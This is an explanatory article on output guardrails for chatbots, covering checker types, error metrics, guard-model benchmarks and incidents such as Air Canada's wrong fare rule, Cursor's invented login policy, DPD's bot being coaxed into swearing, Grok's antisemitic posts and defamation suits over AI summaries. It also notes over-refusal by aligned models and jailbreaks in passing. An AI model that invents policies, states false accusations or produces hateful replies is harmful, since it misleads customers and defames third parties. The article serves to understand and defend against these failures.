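# Output guardrails for language models: checking tone, facts, bias and toxic language

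## What is an output guardrail, and what is it meant to catch?

An output guardrail is a check that releases, changes or blocks a language model's text before a user sees it. It sits outside the model and may be a list of banned words, a small classifier, a second language model or a database lookup. Many applications combine several of these. Companies and public bodies that offer chatbots use output guardrails to catch four faults that damage trust: toxic language, bias, factual errors and the wrong tone. By mid-2026 guardrails had become "standard infrastructure", according to *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026), a study of the models that do much of this checking.

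Some researchers define guardrails more broadly than others. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) defines a guardrail as an algorithm that takes a model's input, its output or both, and determines whether and how to act on them to reduce risk. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) defines it more narrowly, as a function F of the user's prompt u and the model's output w. The guard blocks the output if F(u, w) = 1 and passes it if F(u, w) = 0. This definition leaves out editing the output, which real products allow.

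### One request, from message to screen

Suppose a customer asks a shop's assistant whether it is too late to return a kettle after five weeks. The shop accepts returns for 30 days.

The message first reaches an input guard, which checks the user's request for off-topic questions and attempts to override the assistant's instructions. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, the guard in Amazon's cloud service checks the message against each of the developer's policies in parallel. Each policy is a set of rules about what the system forbids. If the message breaks one, the service sends the user a prepared refusal and discards the model's output.

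The kettle question is harmless, so the model writes an answer. It works from the message, the developer's standing instructions and any documents the application has retrieved, in this case the shop's returns page. Suppose the draft cheerfully tells the customer that there are 60 days, which is plenty of time.

The output guardrail now checks the draft. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit whose output checks can allow an answer, edit it or block it. The Amazon service returns an acceptable answer unchanged; otherwise, it substitutes a prepared message or masks the sensitive part. A guardrail would stop the kettle draft if it compared the draft with the returns page, but not if it checked only for insults.

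The check can be as simple as another call to a language model, which is how *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, the developers' documentation for the British government's chatbot, describes it. The application sends the model the finished answer and a numbered set of rules, and the model returns either a pass, or a fail with the numbers of the broken rules.

### Why a trained model still gets a check

Developers use alignment training to change a model's weights so that it tends to write helpful, truthful and harmless text. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this training makes bad outputs less likely by default, but does not test any particular output against evidence when the model produces it. If a well-trained model misstates a shop's returns period once in a thousand conversations, about a thousand customers will get the wrong information over a million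 conversations.

More training does not easily close that gap. Training examples cover only a sparse sample of the conversations people might have, as *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) points out, and current methods often reduce risk by making models overly cautious, so that they refuse harmless requests. Aligned models also remain vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts that users write to get around the training. *GLiGuard* (2026) gives this vulnerability as the reason for external moderation.

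There is also a practical reason to use guardrails. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) notes that alignment training is costly to update after deployment because it modifies the model itself, whereas a developer can hand moderation to a smaller, separate model. Many developers cannot retrain the main model because they rent it from another company, a position that Ayyamperumal and Ge (2024) describe as common in *Current state of LLM Risks and AI Guardrails*. OpenAI adds the extra layer even though it owns its models. Its *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) calls the approach "defense in depth" and reports that in some launches safety reasoning took as much as 16% of total computing power.

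A simpler alternative is to write the rules into the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before every conversation. A shop can tell its assistant to be polite, quote only the returns page and never mention competitors. These instructions influence the answer, but nothing checks that the model has followed them.

Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, gave five models between 10 and 160 simultaneous rules that a program could verify, such as word counts and forbidden words. By 80 rules, the share of answers that obeyed every rule had fallen to zero for all five. This measure is strict, since a model that kept each of 80 rules 95% of the time, independently, would keep all of them in fewer than 2% of answers. In long conversations, models also break short lists of rules. *SEQUOR* (2026), which tests such conversations, found that adherence declined even when the model had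 only one instruction to follow. In one case from *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026), a user told GPT-5.4 never to recommend a product above $50, and eight turns later it recommended headphones at $349.

Instructions about manner may be the least effective of all. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2026) coded all 17,930 turns of conversations between trial participants and a career-advice agent running on GPT-4o, by then an old model. The agent kept to countable rules, such as a cap on reply length. But it praised participants in half of its turns despite being told not to flatter them, and it almost never challenged them gently, as it had been told to do. Nothing in the running system flagged these failures, and the researchers found them only by reading transcripts.

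The GOV.UK Chat team reached the same limit in practice. Its decision record, *Output guardrails* (2024), explains that adversarial testing had exposed problems the team did not believe it could fix by rewording the prompt, so it added a check after the answer. That check was itself a prompted language model, and OpenAI's *How to implement LLM guardrails* (2023) warns that such a guardrail has the same vulnerabilities as the model it checks. But the guardrail has a narrower task. It only has to answer a few questions about a finished text, and a developer can leave out the long conversation that diluted the original instructions.

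### The four faults and their borders

Toxic language insults, threatens or demeans a person or group, openly or by implication. For the open kind, the instructions to human raters in *CausalDetox* (2026) list hate speech, slurs, dehumanizing language, threats and harassment. The policy in *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study of language models as evaluators, also covers coded language and seemingly neutral statements that marginalize a group.

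Bias has two forms, and they need different tests. A single answer may contain a stereotype, or a model may treat groups differently across many answers, none of which looks wrong by itself. Ayyamperumal and Ge define bias as systematic deviation that favors some individuals or groups over others, which mainly describes the second form.

Factual errors include hallucinations, which are statements that the model presents as fact but that are false or have no support in its sources. An unsupported statement can still be true. If the assistant adds that the kettle has a two-year warranty, and it does, the statement is correct even though the returns page does not support it. An answer can also repeat the returns page faithfully and be wrong because the page is out of date. Dong and colleagues include hallucination among the problems a guardrail should address but leave out accuracy in general,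 which they regard as a benchmark for the model and arguably outside a guardrail's scope. This distinction would not matter to the customer, and OpenAI's 2023 guide lists fact-checking among the common output guardrails.

Tone is the manner of an answer rather than its content, including its formality, warmth and fit with an organization's style rules. No single standard applies everywhere, since a joke that suits a games shop would be a serious lapse at a funeral home.

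These distinctions matter because a checker for one fault can be useless for catching a related one. A tone checker would score the draft about the kettle well because it is polite, even though it is false. A pleasant tone isn't evidence of truth, and warmer models may even make more errors. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, trained five models to be warmer and found error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than in the originals. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute the cause. In their experiments, even training in a neutral tone made models less reliable, which suggests that the change in training data was responsible. Training that suited both the task and the tone improved both empathy and reliability.

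Now suppose the assistant replies that the limit is 30 days, as the customer would know if they had read the receipt like everyone else. The answer is true but rude. It would pass a fact check, and probably a toxicity check because the insult is mild, so only a tone check would catch it.

Stereotypes in friendly words are harder to catch. An assistant that offers a woman "a simpler version" of the kettle's manual uses no hostile words. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes a harsher version of the problem, which researchers created deliberately by contaminating the training data of small models. Given prompts in African American Vernacular English, the models wrote responses that linked the speakers with laziness and crime. Detoxify, a widely used toxicity classifier, still gave relatively low scores in several test conditions.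 Because the researchers planted the bias, the result does not show how common it is in ordinary models, but it does show that the detector can miss it.

A slur raises the opposite difficulty when a history teacher asks what a propaganda poster said and the assistant quotes it. Philosophers distinguish using a word from mentioning it, and *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) describes how classifiers that miss this difference flag people who quote hateful language in order to oppose it. The policy in *Jagged Judges* states that academic discussion and direct quotes for analysis are not inherently toxic, an exception that a list of banned words cannot apply.

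### What a checker has to read

A checker can usually detect toxic language, an unsuitable tone or a stereotype from a single answer, though it may also need the style rules and the user's message to assess toxicity and tone. For example, a breezy greeting is inappropriate if the user has just reported a death.

Factual errors are different because a checker can't detect that "you have 60 days" is false from the sentence alone. It has to compare the answer with the returns page or another reliable source. When the application has supplied documents, the checker tests for grounding, which means that the documents support every claim in the answer.

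A checker cannot detect unequal treatment from a single answer. For example, two job references, one for a man and one for a woman, may both be courteous and accurate while one praises leadership and the other punctuality. Ayyamperumal and Ge describe the usual test, counterfactual evaluation, which changes a protected attribute such as gender and compares the outputs. Because a model's answers also vary at random, researchers collect several answers to the same question before drawing a conclusion. A guardrail that checks answers one at a time before release can catch biased content, but it cannot make these comparisons. Developers have to look for unequal treatment through testing before launch and audits of stored conversations.

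### Four kinds of checker

A word rule compares the text with a list or a pattern. For instance, the word filter in AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* blocks exact matches, such as profanity or competitors' names.

A trained classifier learns from labeled examples and returns a score for new text. OpenAI notes that a traditional classifier isn't given the policy and has to infer it from thousands of examples of safe and unsafe content, so changing the policy means retraining the classifier. Guard models are language models that developers train to label text as allowed or not. They are also trained classifiers, but some newer ones take a written policy as input.

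An LLM judge is a general language model that a developer prompts to assess the answer against stated criteria, often on a scale of 1 to 5. The developer can change the policy just by editing the prompt, but each check is slower and more expensive than it would be with a small classifier.

A logic or database check compares a claim with a stored fact or a formal rule. It could check "60 days" against the 30 days in the shop's records without any judgment, but only because someone had entered that figure.

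### Counting the errors

Every checker errs in two directions. Take 100 answers, of which 10 break the rules, and a guardrail that flags 12.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden answers | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Acceptable answers | 4 | 86 | 90 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

The two forbidden answers that got through are misses, and the miss rate is 2 out of 10, or 20%. The four acceptable answers that the guardrail flagged are false alarms, and the false alarm rate is 4 out of 90, or about 4%. Recall is the share of forbidden answers that the guardrail flags, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are forbidden, here 8 out of 12, or 67%.

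F1 combines the last two in a single score from 0 to 100:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For this guardrail it comes to about 73. Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, would be 94%, but that overstates its performance, because a guardrail that passed every answer would score 90% and catch nothing. Amer and colleagues make the related point that it is easy to eliminate either kind of error alone, since a guardrail that blocks every answer has no misses and one that passes every answer has no false alarms.

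Real F1 scores are not far from the one in the example. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* gives the larger of its two guard models 82.9 on the company's own moderation test and 79.3 on ToxicChat, a public set of user messages to a chatbot. But an F1 score doesn't show the balance between missed forbidden answers and false alarms. If the precision and recall in the example were swapped, the F1 would be the same, but the guardrail would let through one forbidden answer in three instead of one in five.

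Precision also falls as the fault gets rarer. If one answer in a thousand were forbidden instead of one in ten, and the miss and false alarm rates stayed the same, fewer than 2% of flags would be correct.

All these figures depend on knowing the correct verdict, which for toxicity is based on human opinion. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) counts a comment as benign if people did not consider it offensive or toxic, and as a false positive if the model calls such a comment toxic.

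Most checkers produce a score, and a developer chooses the threshold above which the guardrail acts. For the guard model Llama Guard 3, Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* describes using the probability of the first token (the first unit of text in the model's verdict) as the score for "unsafe" and then applying a threshold. Lowering the threshold in the example might catch 9 of the 10 forbidden answers but raise the false alarms from 4 to 15. Recall would rise to 90% and precision would fall to 38%.

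The better setting depends on how much damage each kind of error would do. OpenAI warns that false alarms make an assistant seem less helpful and that misses can do a business lasting harm. The GOV.UK Chat team, about to run a closed pilot, worried more about false alarms and accepted that some bad answers would get through.

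## How have bad answers cost companies trust and money?

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died that day, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. The chatbot replied that customers who had "already travelled" could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two full-price flights and applied for the difference within a week, but the airline did not accept claims after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages and the rest in interest and fees.

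The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to an Air Canada page with the correct rule, which ruled out claims once travel was complete. A grounding check that compared the reply with that page could have caught the contradiction. A word filter, a toxicity classifier and a tone check would all have passed the courteous reply. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, so the reply may have been a fixed script written by an employee. If so, the airline only needed to correct the script, whereas a language model can word the same mistake differently each time.

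In April 2025, the support chatbot at Cursor, a coding tool, invented a rule. Customers were being logged out whenever they switched devices, and one of them wrote to support. Fortune reported that the chatbot, called "Sam", replied by email that this was "expected behavior" under a new login policy. eWeek quotes the email as describing "one device per subscription as a core security feature". Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell told customers on Reddit that the company had no such policy.

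This error is harder to catch than Air Canada's. Because the rule did not exist, Cursor may have had no page about it, and a checker that looked only for contradictions could have passed the email. A stricter checker that requires support for every claim would have flagged it, but it would also raise more false alarms on true but unsupported statements, like the kettle's two-year warranty.

### Swearing and hate speech

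In January 2024 Ashley Beauchamp, a customer of the parcel company DPD, could not get a useful answer from its support chatbot and gave it other tasks instead. The chatbot agreed to swear, beginning with "Fuck yeah!", according to Fortune (2024). It also wrote a haiku about how useless it was. HCAMag's *AI chatbot calls DPD 'worst delivery firm in the world'* quotes another of its replies about the company: "They are slow, unreliable, and their customer service is terrible." DPD switched off the AI part of the chat. In a statement quoted in Silicon UK's *DPD Disables AI Chatbot After It Swears At Customer*, the company said it had run such a feature successfully for years and that an error had occurred after a system update the day before.

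A list of banned words would have stopped the swearing but not the haiku, because a delivery company's assistant may need words like "useless", "slow" and "unreliable" when a customer complains about a parcel. A toxicity classifier might have passed the haiku too, because the target was a company rather than a person or group. A tone check with a rule against disparaging the company would have been most likely to work. Since Beauchamp had asked for both the swearing and the haiku, an input guard could also have rejected his requests.

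Virgin Money had the opposite problem a year later. Hogg (2025), in *Virgin Money chatbot tells off customer who typed word ‘virgin’*, reported that the bank apologized after its chatbot reprimanded a customer for using a word in the bank's own name. The likely cause is a word filter that ignored context. The filter apparently reacted to the customer's message, but it would misfire on the chatbot's answers too. Its false alarm also led the chatbot to reply in the wrong tone, which a tone check is meant to prevent.

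Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to people's posts on the social network X, so its bad answers are public. On July 8, 2025, it praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and made biased generalizations about people with Jewish surnames. xAI froze the account that day and restored it on July 12, according to Dataconomy.

xAI apologized and blamed a change to the software around the model. The statement, which KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes, traced the posts to an update "upstream of the @grok bot" that had been active for 16 hours and had nothing to do with the underlying language model. Old code in the update had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones, as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports. Dataconomy adds that the instructions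 in question included "tell it like it is" and "reflect the tone and context of the post".

That explanation may be incomplete. Over the preceding holiday weekend, xAI had also changed Grok's published instructions, telling it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. Before xAI gave its account, Czopek (2025) judged in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that Grok's training and the material it draws on had probably contributed too.

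If xAI's account is right, new instructions made the model's answers hateful even though the model itself had not changed, which is a good argument for a check outside the model. A guard model with its own fixed policy would not have received those instructions, and open praise of Hitler is among the easiest things for a toxicity classifier to recognize. A tone check that took its style rules from the same instructions might have failed, because a hateful reply to a hateful post does reflect the post's tone. DPD and xAI both blamed an update, which is a reason to retest the whole system after any change to the software or instructions, even when the model stays the same.

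It is harder to establish how much trust these companies lost. Fortune wrote of "a wave of cancellations" at Cursor, while eWeek described only customers who threatened to cancel. We also can't use these incidents to rank the four faults by harm. Journalists pick up funny or shocking answers, so a rude haiku gets more coverage than a wrong returns period, and the companies differed in their customers and in how fast they apologized. A fair comparison would need an experiment in which similar people received a wrong, a rude or a biased answer from the same assistant. Unequal treatment rarely makes the news through incidents like these, because a customer who gets a worse answer than someone else usually never sees the other answer.

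### Who is liable for a chatbot's statements?

Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. Another page on the site had the correct information, but customers had no reason to trust one part of the site over another. Rivers found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because it owed Moffatt a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and because Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer and lost money. This small-claims decision does not bind other courts.

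In defamation cases, the person harmed is usually not the one who asked the question. In May 2026 LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, ruled on a complaint by two publishers about AI Overviews, the generated summaries that Google shows with its search results. Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam" to one company's name. The resulting summary opened with "yes" and accused the publishers of luring customers into subscription traps and often changing names to cover their tracks.

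The court rejected Google's argument that it was only presenting other websites' information. It treated the summary as Google's own statement because the summary had its own wording and structure and made some claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The first source cited, a law firm's warning about another business, did not mention the publishers. The court issued a preliminary injunction against most of the accusations, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. In June 2026 the ruling was not yet final and Google planned to appeal, according to the news report *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*.

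The Munich judges came close to describing a grounding check. They reasoned that Google could at least have compared its summaries with the pages behind them, and that it had not done so even after the publishers complained. They left open whether the duty to check begins only with a complaint. Such a comparison would have exposed claims that no linked page made, but not a false accusation that appeared on one of the pages, and Google pointed to many angry customer reviews of the publishers.

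A court in Georgia had reached the opposite result a year earlier, in a case that Goldman (2025), in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, analyzes. A journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit, and the answer falsely said that the radio host Mark Walters stood accused of embezzling from a gun-rights foundation. Walters sued OpenAI and lost on three grounds, each of which was sufficient alone, as Tedone (2026) notes:

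- Riehl could not reasonably have taken the answer as fact. The journalist had seen repeated warnings about errors, knew that this version's data ended before the lawsuit began, and recognized the accusation as invented within 90 minutes.
- Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. He gave no evidence of what a careful publisher would have done, and he did not rebut an expert who called OpenAI's efforts against such errors industry-leading.
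- Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual damages.

Goldman considers the case too weak to be much of a guide to future ones. But the second ground matters for guardrails. The judge refused to treat OpenAI as negligent merely for releasing a product it knew would make mistakes, and asked instead what reasonable care required. As output checks become common, a better-prepared plaintiff could argue that a careful company would have used them. Goldman warns that such arguments lead to expensive disputes over the industry standard, and that large companies in effect set that standard.

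The two results conflict less than they seem to. The publishers wanted an order to stop, which does not require fault under German law, while Walters had to prove fault to win damages. The Georgia judge also considered only one reader, a journalist who knew how ChatGPT tends to behave, while the Munich judges considered people who skim search results. The Munich judges found that nothing in the summary itself warned such readers that it might be unreliable, and added that the feature would lose much of its value if users had to check every link.

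American courts have not settled how far a disclaimer protects a search summary. Mealey's *Google* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Google told a federal judge in Illinois that ordinary users would not believe AI Overviews convey facts, because of their disclaimers. James Keene, who describes himself as a former FBI operative, is suing Google, also in federal court in Illinois, over summaries that allegedly said he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), the judge let part of the case proceed in September. Keene filed an amended complaint on October 14, alleging that the false statements had continued until late September, and Google had not responded by the next day.

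In a similar Delaware suit, the Superior Court's *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026) lists 22 statements that Google's AI tools allegedly made about the activist Robby Starbuck between August and October 2025, including accusations of sexual assault and a criminal conviction. Google does not contend that they are true. On July 24, 2026, the judge refused to dismiss the suit, which required only that Starbuck could conceivably win. She did not rule on liability, and she did not decide whether AI output can be defamatory, because Google had assumed for its motion that it can. Starbuck had earlier sued Meta over its chatbot and then dropped the case, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

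A toxicity classifier would probably have passed many of these statements, since an accusation can be worded neutrally. Starbuck alleges that the tools also cited invented sources. If so, checking that each source exists could have stopped some of the answers without judging whether the accusations were true. The chatbot's statements about itself also need checking. The complaint's figure of 2,843,917 people who saw false claims about Starbuck came from Google's AI, and Google calls it unreliable.

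Earlier complaints may matter a great deal in these suits. If Starbuck counts as a public figure, he must prove "actual malice", meaning that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. He raised the problem publicly in December 2023 and sent his second letter to Google's legal department on August 12, 2025, two days before the first of the 22 statements.

A complaint also makes the guardrail's task easier because it gives a name and a specific claim to look for. In the Munich case, the publishers complained on February 2, 2026, and said that a search eight days later still produced much the same text. Later summaries told readers not to confuse the company with the dubious business. Once the complaint arrived, a guardrail could have held back the summary by checking for the publisher's name alongside the disputed accusations. Blocking every answer that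 mentioned the publisher would have been simpler, but it would have suppressed accurate answers too.

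## How is toxic language detected?

The simplest method is to check the text against a word list, which needs no training, adds almost no delay and always gives the same result for the same text.

Word lists can block harmless text and miss toxic text. A list that matches parts of words blocks the town name Scunthorpe, and one that matches only whole words misses "id1ot". More seriously, a list doesn't account for meaning, so it passes "Perhaps reading isn't your strength", which insults a customer in ordinary words. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) notes that keyword rules handle clear-cut cases well but can struggle with satire and coded language. A list still makes sense for words that an application should never display, such as swear words on a children's site.

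### Classifiers that score a text

To build a scoring classifier, people label thousands of comments as toxic or not, and a developer trains a neural network to reproduce their labels. For a new text the network computes a number z, which can be positive or negative, and converts it into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A z of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a z of 2 gives 0.88. Because the network processes the whole sentence, it can learn that "kill" is harmless in "kill the process" but threatening in some other sentences.

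The best-known scoring classifier is Perspective API, which Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017 for moderating online comments. It scores a short text for toxicity and for attributes such as insult, threat and profanity. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) write that it succeeded partly because it was free and fast, responding in about 100 milliseconds and handling 500 million requests a day at its peak. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all later used it to evaluate their models' output and remove harmful training data, according to Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023).

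Jigsaw is closing Perspective. According to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will run until December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw offers no direct help with moving to another tool.

Developers choosing a replacement for Perspective can learn from its weaknesses. Its score gave the model's confidence that a text was toxic, assuming that half of all texts are. Users could easily misread a score of 0.8 as meaning that 80% of people would object or that the text was severely toxic. The service also scored only the first 501 characters, so it would have missed an insult at the end of a long answer.

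Jigsaw also retrained the model without giving users a way to stay on the old version. Hartmann and colleagues report that when researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of sentence openings for testing language models, about 10,000 openings changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way. A guardrail with a fixed threshold would have become more lenient without its developer changing anything.

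The obvious replacements share some of these problems. Detoxify, a free classifier that developers can run themselves, was trained on Jigsaw's public comment data. According to its documentation, it scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author", so it may flag a cheerful phrase like "damn good kettle". OpenAI's moderation service is free and covers 13 categories, but OpenAI can change the underlying model without changing the name developers use to call it.

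### Guard models with built-in categories

Llama Guard, which Meta released in 2023, is a general language model trained further on labeled conversations to apply a list of forbidden categories. It receives the categories, the user's message and the assistant's answer, then writes "safe", or "unsafe" with the code of the violated category. Including the user's message helps because an answer such as "yes, all of them" could be hateful or harmless, depending on the question.

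Llama Guard 3 uses 14 categories from MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium. They include violent crimes, defamation and sexual content. Only one concerns hate. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) quotes its definition as content that "demeans or dehumanizes people on the basis of their sensitive, personal characteristics".

Other guard models give different kinds of verdict. WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, makes three yes-or-no judgements: whether the request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard adds a third label, "controversial", between safe and unsafe, so developers can choose whether to block or release controversial answers.

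Google's ShieldGemma produces a probability. Its input includes a written policy, such as a ban on hate speech, and the model computes how strongly it favors "Yes" (the text breaks the policy) or "No" as its next token:

P(violation) = e^yes / (e^yes + e^no)

Here "yes" and "no" stand for the model's raw scores for those two tokens. If "yes" is 2 and "no" is 1, the probability of "yes" is 0.73. This is above the usual threshold of 0.5, so the guardrail would act.

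These models are slower than a word list, and their published times can be hard to compare. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 29 milliseconds per check for the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 and 64 for Qwen3Guard of the same size. *GLiGuard* reports 426 milliseconds for the same Qwen3Guard model on a short text. The two results are probably closer than they appear, because *REALGUARD* processed eight texts at once and reported the time per text. At 64 milliseconds per text, the batch of eight took about 510 milliseconds, and a customer waiting for a single answer would wait closer to that long than to 64 milliseconds.

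Much of the delay comes from generating the verdict. ShieldGemma's largest version has 27 billion parameters, but it generates only a "Yes" or "No" and took 85 milliseconds on the short text, a fifth of Qwen3Guard's time.

### Guards that follow a developer's own policy

Built-in categories, such as crime and hate speech, suit some applications poorly. For example, a shop may want to forbid mockery of its customers, which is neither. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two guard models that apply whatever policy the developer supplies with each check. It made them by fine-tuning its open gpt-oss models to reason about a written policy before assigning a label.

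The developer sends the model the policy and the text. The model writes out its reasoning, then returns a label in the requested format, which can be just 0 or 1 or include the number of the broken rule and a short explanation. According to the user guide, a policy should contain instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and doesn't break it, and examples near the boundary. The shop's policy might forbid remarks about a customer's intelligence or memory, and give "as anyone could see from the receipt" as a violation and "the date is on your receipt" as acceptable.

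The models can work with policies of about 10,000 tokens, but OpenAI's early tests suggested that 400 to 600 tokens (roughly 300 to 450 English words) is best. Adding more policies to the same check lowers accuracy slightly.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) tested the models on several policies at once and counted a text as correct only if every label was right, which makes the scores look low. The larger model scored 46.3% and the smaller 43.6%. The larger gpt-oss model without the extra training scored 32.5%, and GPT-5, then OpenAI's flagship, scored 43.2% with reasoning switched on. On two easier tests, OpenAI's 2022 moderation data and ToxicChat, both safeguard models had an F1 of about 80.

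OpenAI also states that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labeled examples can still do better than these models. This matters most to large platforms, because a shop that has just launched an assistant won't have that many labeled answers. For such a shop, a written policy may be the only practical way to enforce an unusual rule.

The main drawback is that checks take longer. OpenAI gives no timings for gpt-oss-safeguard, but Liu and colleagues timed GuardReasoner, a guard model that writes about 270 tokens of reasoning before its verdict. The 8-billion-parameter version took 792 milliseconds per text, 27 times as long as Llama Guard 3. To save time, OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers first and sends only the texts they select to its internal reasoning model.

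Written reasoning may not be necessary for accuracy. In detecting harmful answers, GuardReasoner had an F1 score of 81.0, while Qwen3Guard scored 81.3 without writing any reasoning. Liu and colleagues' model, REALGUARD, replaces written reasoning with internal numerical states. It scored 81.6 in 57 milliseconds and writes an explanation only on request.

A guard's reasoning does not always match its label. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) found in *ConsisGuard* that such guards sometimes identify a harm in their reasoning and then label the text safe, or describe a harmless text and then label it unsafe. A developer who keeps the explanations for later review should check that they agree with the labels.

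### Small encoders

GLiGuard, which Fastino Labs released in May 2026, is an encoder, like the older classifiers. It processes the whole text at once and returns scores, whereas most guard models are decoders, which generate their verdict one token at a time. GLiGuard has 0.3 billion parameters, compared with 7 to 27 billion for the guard models in its comparison.

Unlike an older classifier, GLiGuard receives the names of its labels as part of the input. The check works as follows:

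1. The program puts the tasks and their possible labels, such as "safe" and "unsafe", in front of the text, with a special marker before each label.
2. The encoder processes the labels and the text together, so the numbers it computes at each marker depend on both.
3. A small network turns the numbers at each marker into a score for that label.
4. If only one label can apply, the scores become probabilities that add up to 1. If several can apply, as with types of harm, each label gets its own probability.

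The program marks an answer as unsafe if the safety label is "unsafe" or if any type of harm scores above 0.5. An answer that GLiGuard identifies as a refusal always counts as safe. The developers trained the model on WildGuard's training data and used GPT-4.1 to label the types of harm.

GLiGuard was up to 16.6 times as fast as the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard. It took 26 to 73 milliseconds per check, depending on the length of the text, while Qwen3Guard took 423 to 486. The difference may be partly due to the software running the models, not just their size, because a Qwen3Guard model half as large was no faster in the same test.

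### How well do guard models catch harmful answers?

Many published scores are for checking users' requests, so they are weak evidence of how well a guard model checks answers. Three 2026 studies tested guard models on answers. *GLiGuard* averages scores from four public test sets equally, while Liu and colleagues give larger sets more weight. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) built a new set of 5,000 answers in English and Chinese and ran 18 guard models on it. The table gives F1 scores.

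| Guard model | *GLiGuard* | Liu and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard, 8B | – | 79.1 | 86.1 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 84.1 | 81.3 | 83.6 |
| GLiGuard, 0.3B | 82.7 | – | – |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20B | – | – | 81.4 |
| WildGuard, 7B | 82.4 | 77.9 | 69.9 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | – | 65.1 | 66.0 |
| Llama Guard 4, 12B | 70.8 | 64.4 | 62.9 |
| ShieldGemma, 27B | 66.5 | – | – |
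| ShieldGemma, 9B | – | – | 57.9 |

Qwen3Guard does well in all three studies and Llama Guard 4 does poorly, even though Llama Guard 4 is larger than Qwen3Guard and newer than Llama Guard 3. Size and age are poor guides to quality. WildGuard's score varies by more than 12 points between studies, so it is only safe to compare scores within a column.

GLiGuard's average score depends heavily on SafeRLHF, one of the four test sets, where it beat every other model by 14 points or more. Without SafeRLHF, it would trail Qwen3Guard by 6.5 points instead of 1.4. On XSTest, which includes harmless texts that resemble harmful ones, it scored 74.3 against Qwen3Guard's 92.1. Its developers found that trigger words in harmless texts sometimes mislead it, which is a problem for an assistant whose customers ask about killing weeds or shooting photographs.

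Wu and colleagues took most of their labels from a majority vote of three language models, so the scores they report mainly measure agreement with those models. One of the three comes from Alibaba, so the labels may favor Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. Wu and colleagues also asked the guard models to copy out the words that justified each verdict. When judging answers, the best model scored only 13.7 out of 100 for overlap between the words it copied and the reference passages. A guardrail that masks only the offending words would need to locate them much more accurately.

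### A high score may say little about insults

Most of these tests concern harmful content in general, particularly help with crimes and other dangerous acts. Wu and colleagues give the example of a request for ways to hide mace, a self-defense spray, from airport security, which a model could comply with in entirely courteous language.

In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, OpenAI's moderation tool averaged an F1 of 16.7 on five sets of harmful answers, lower than any other system they tested. It scored 79.0 on OpenAI's own moderation data. The difference is probably because OpenAI built the tool to find hate, harassment, sexual content, self-harm and violence, while many of the harmful answers were instructions that contained none of these.

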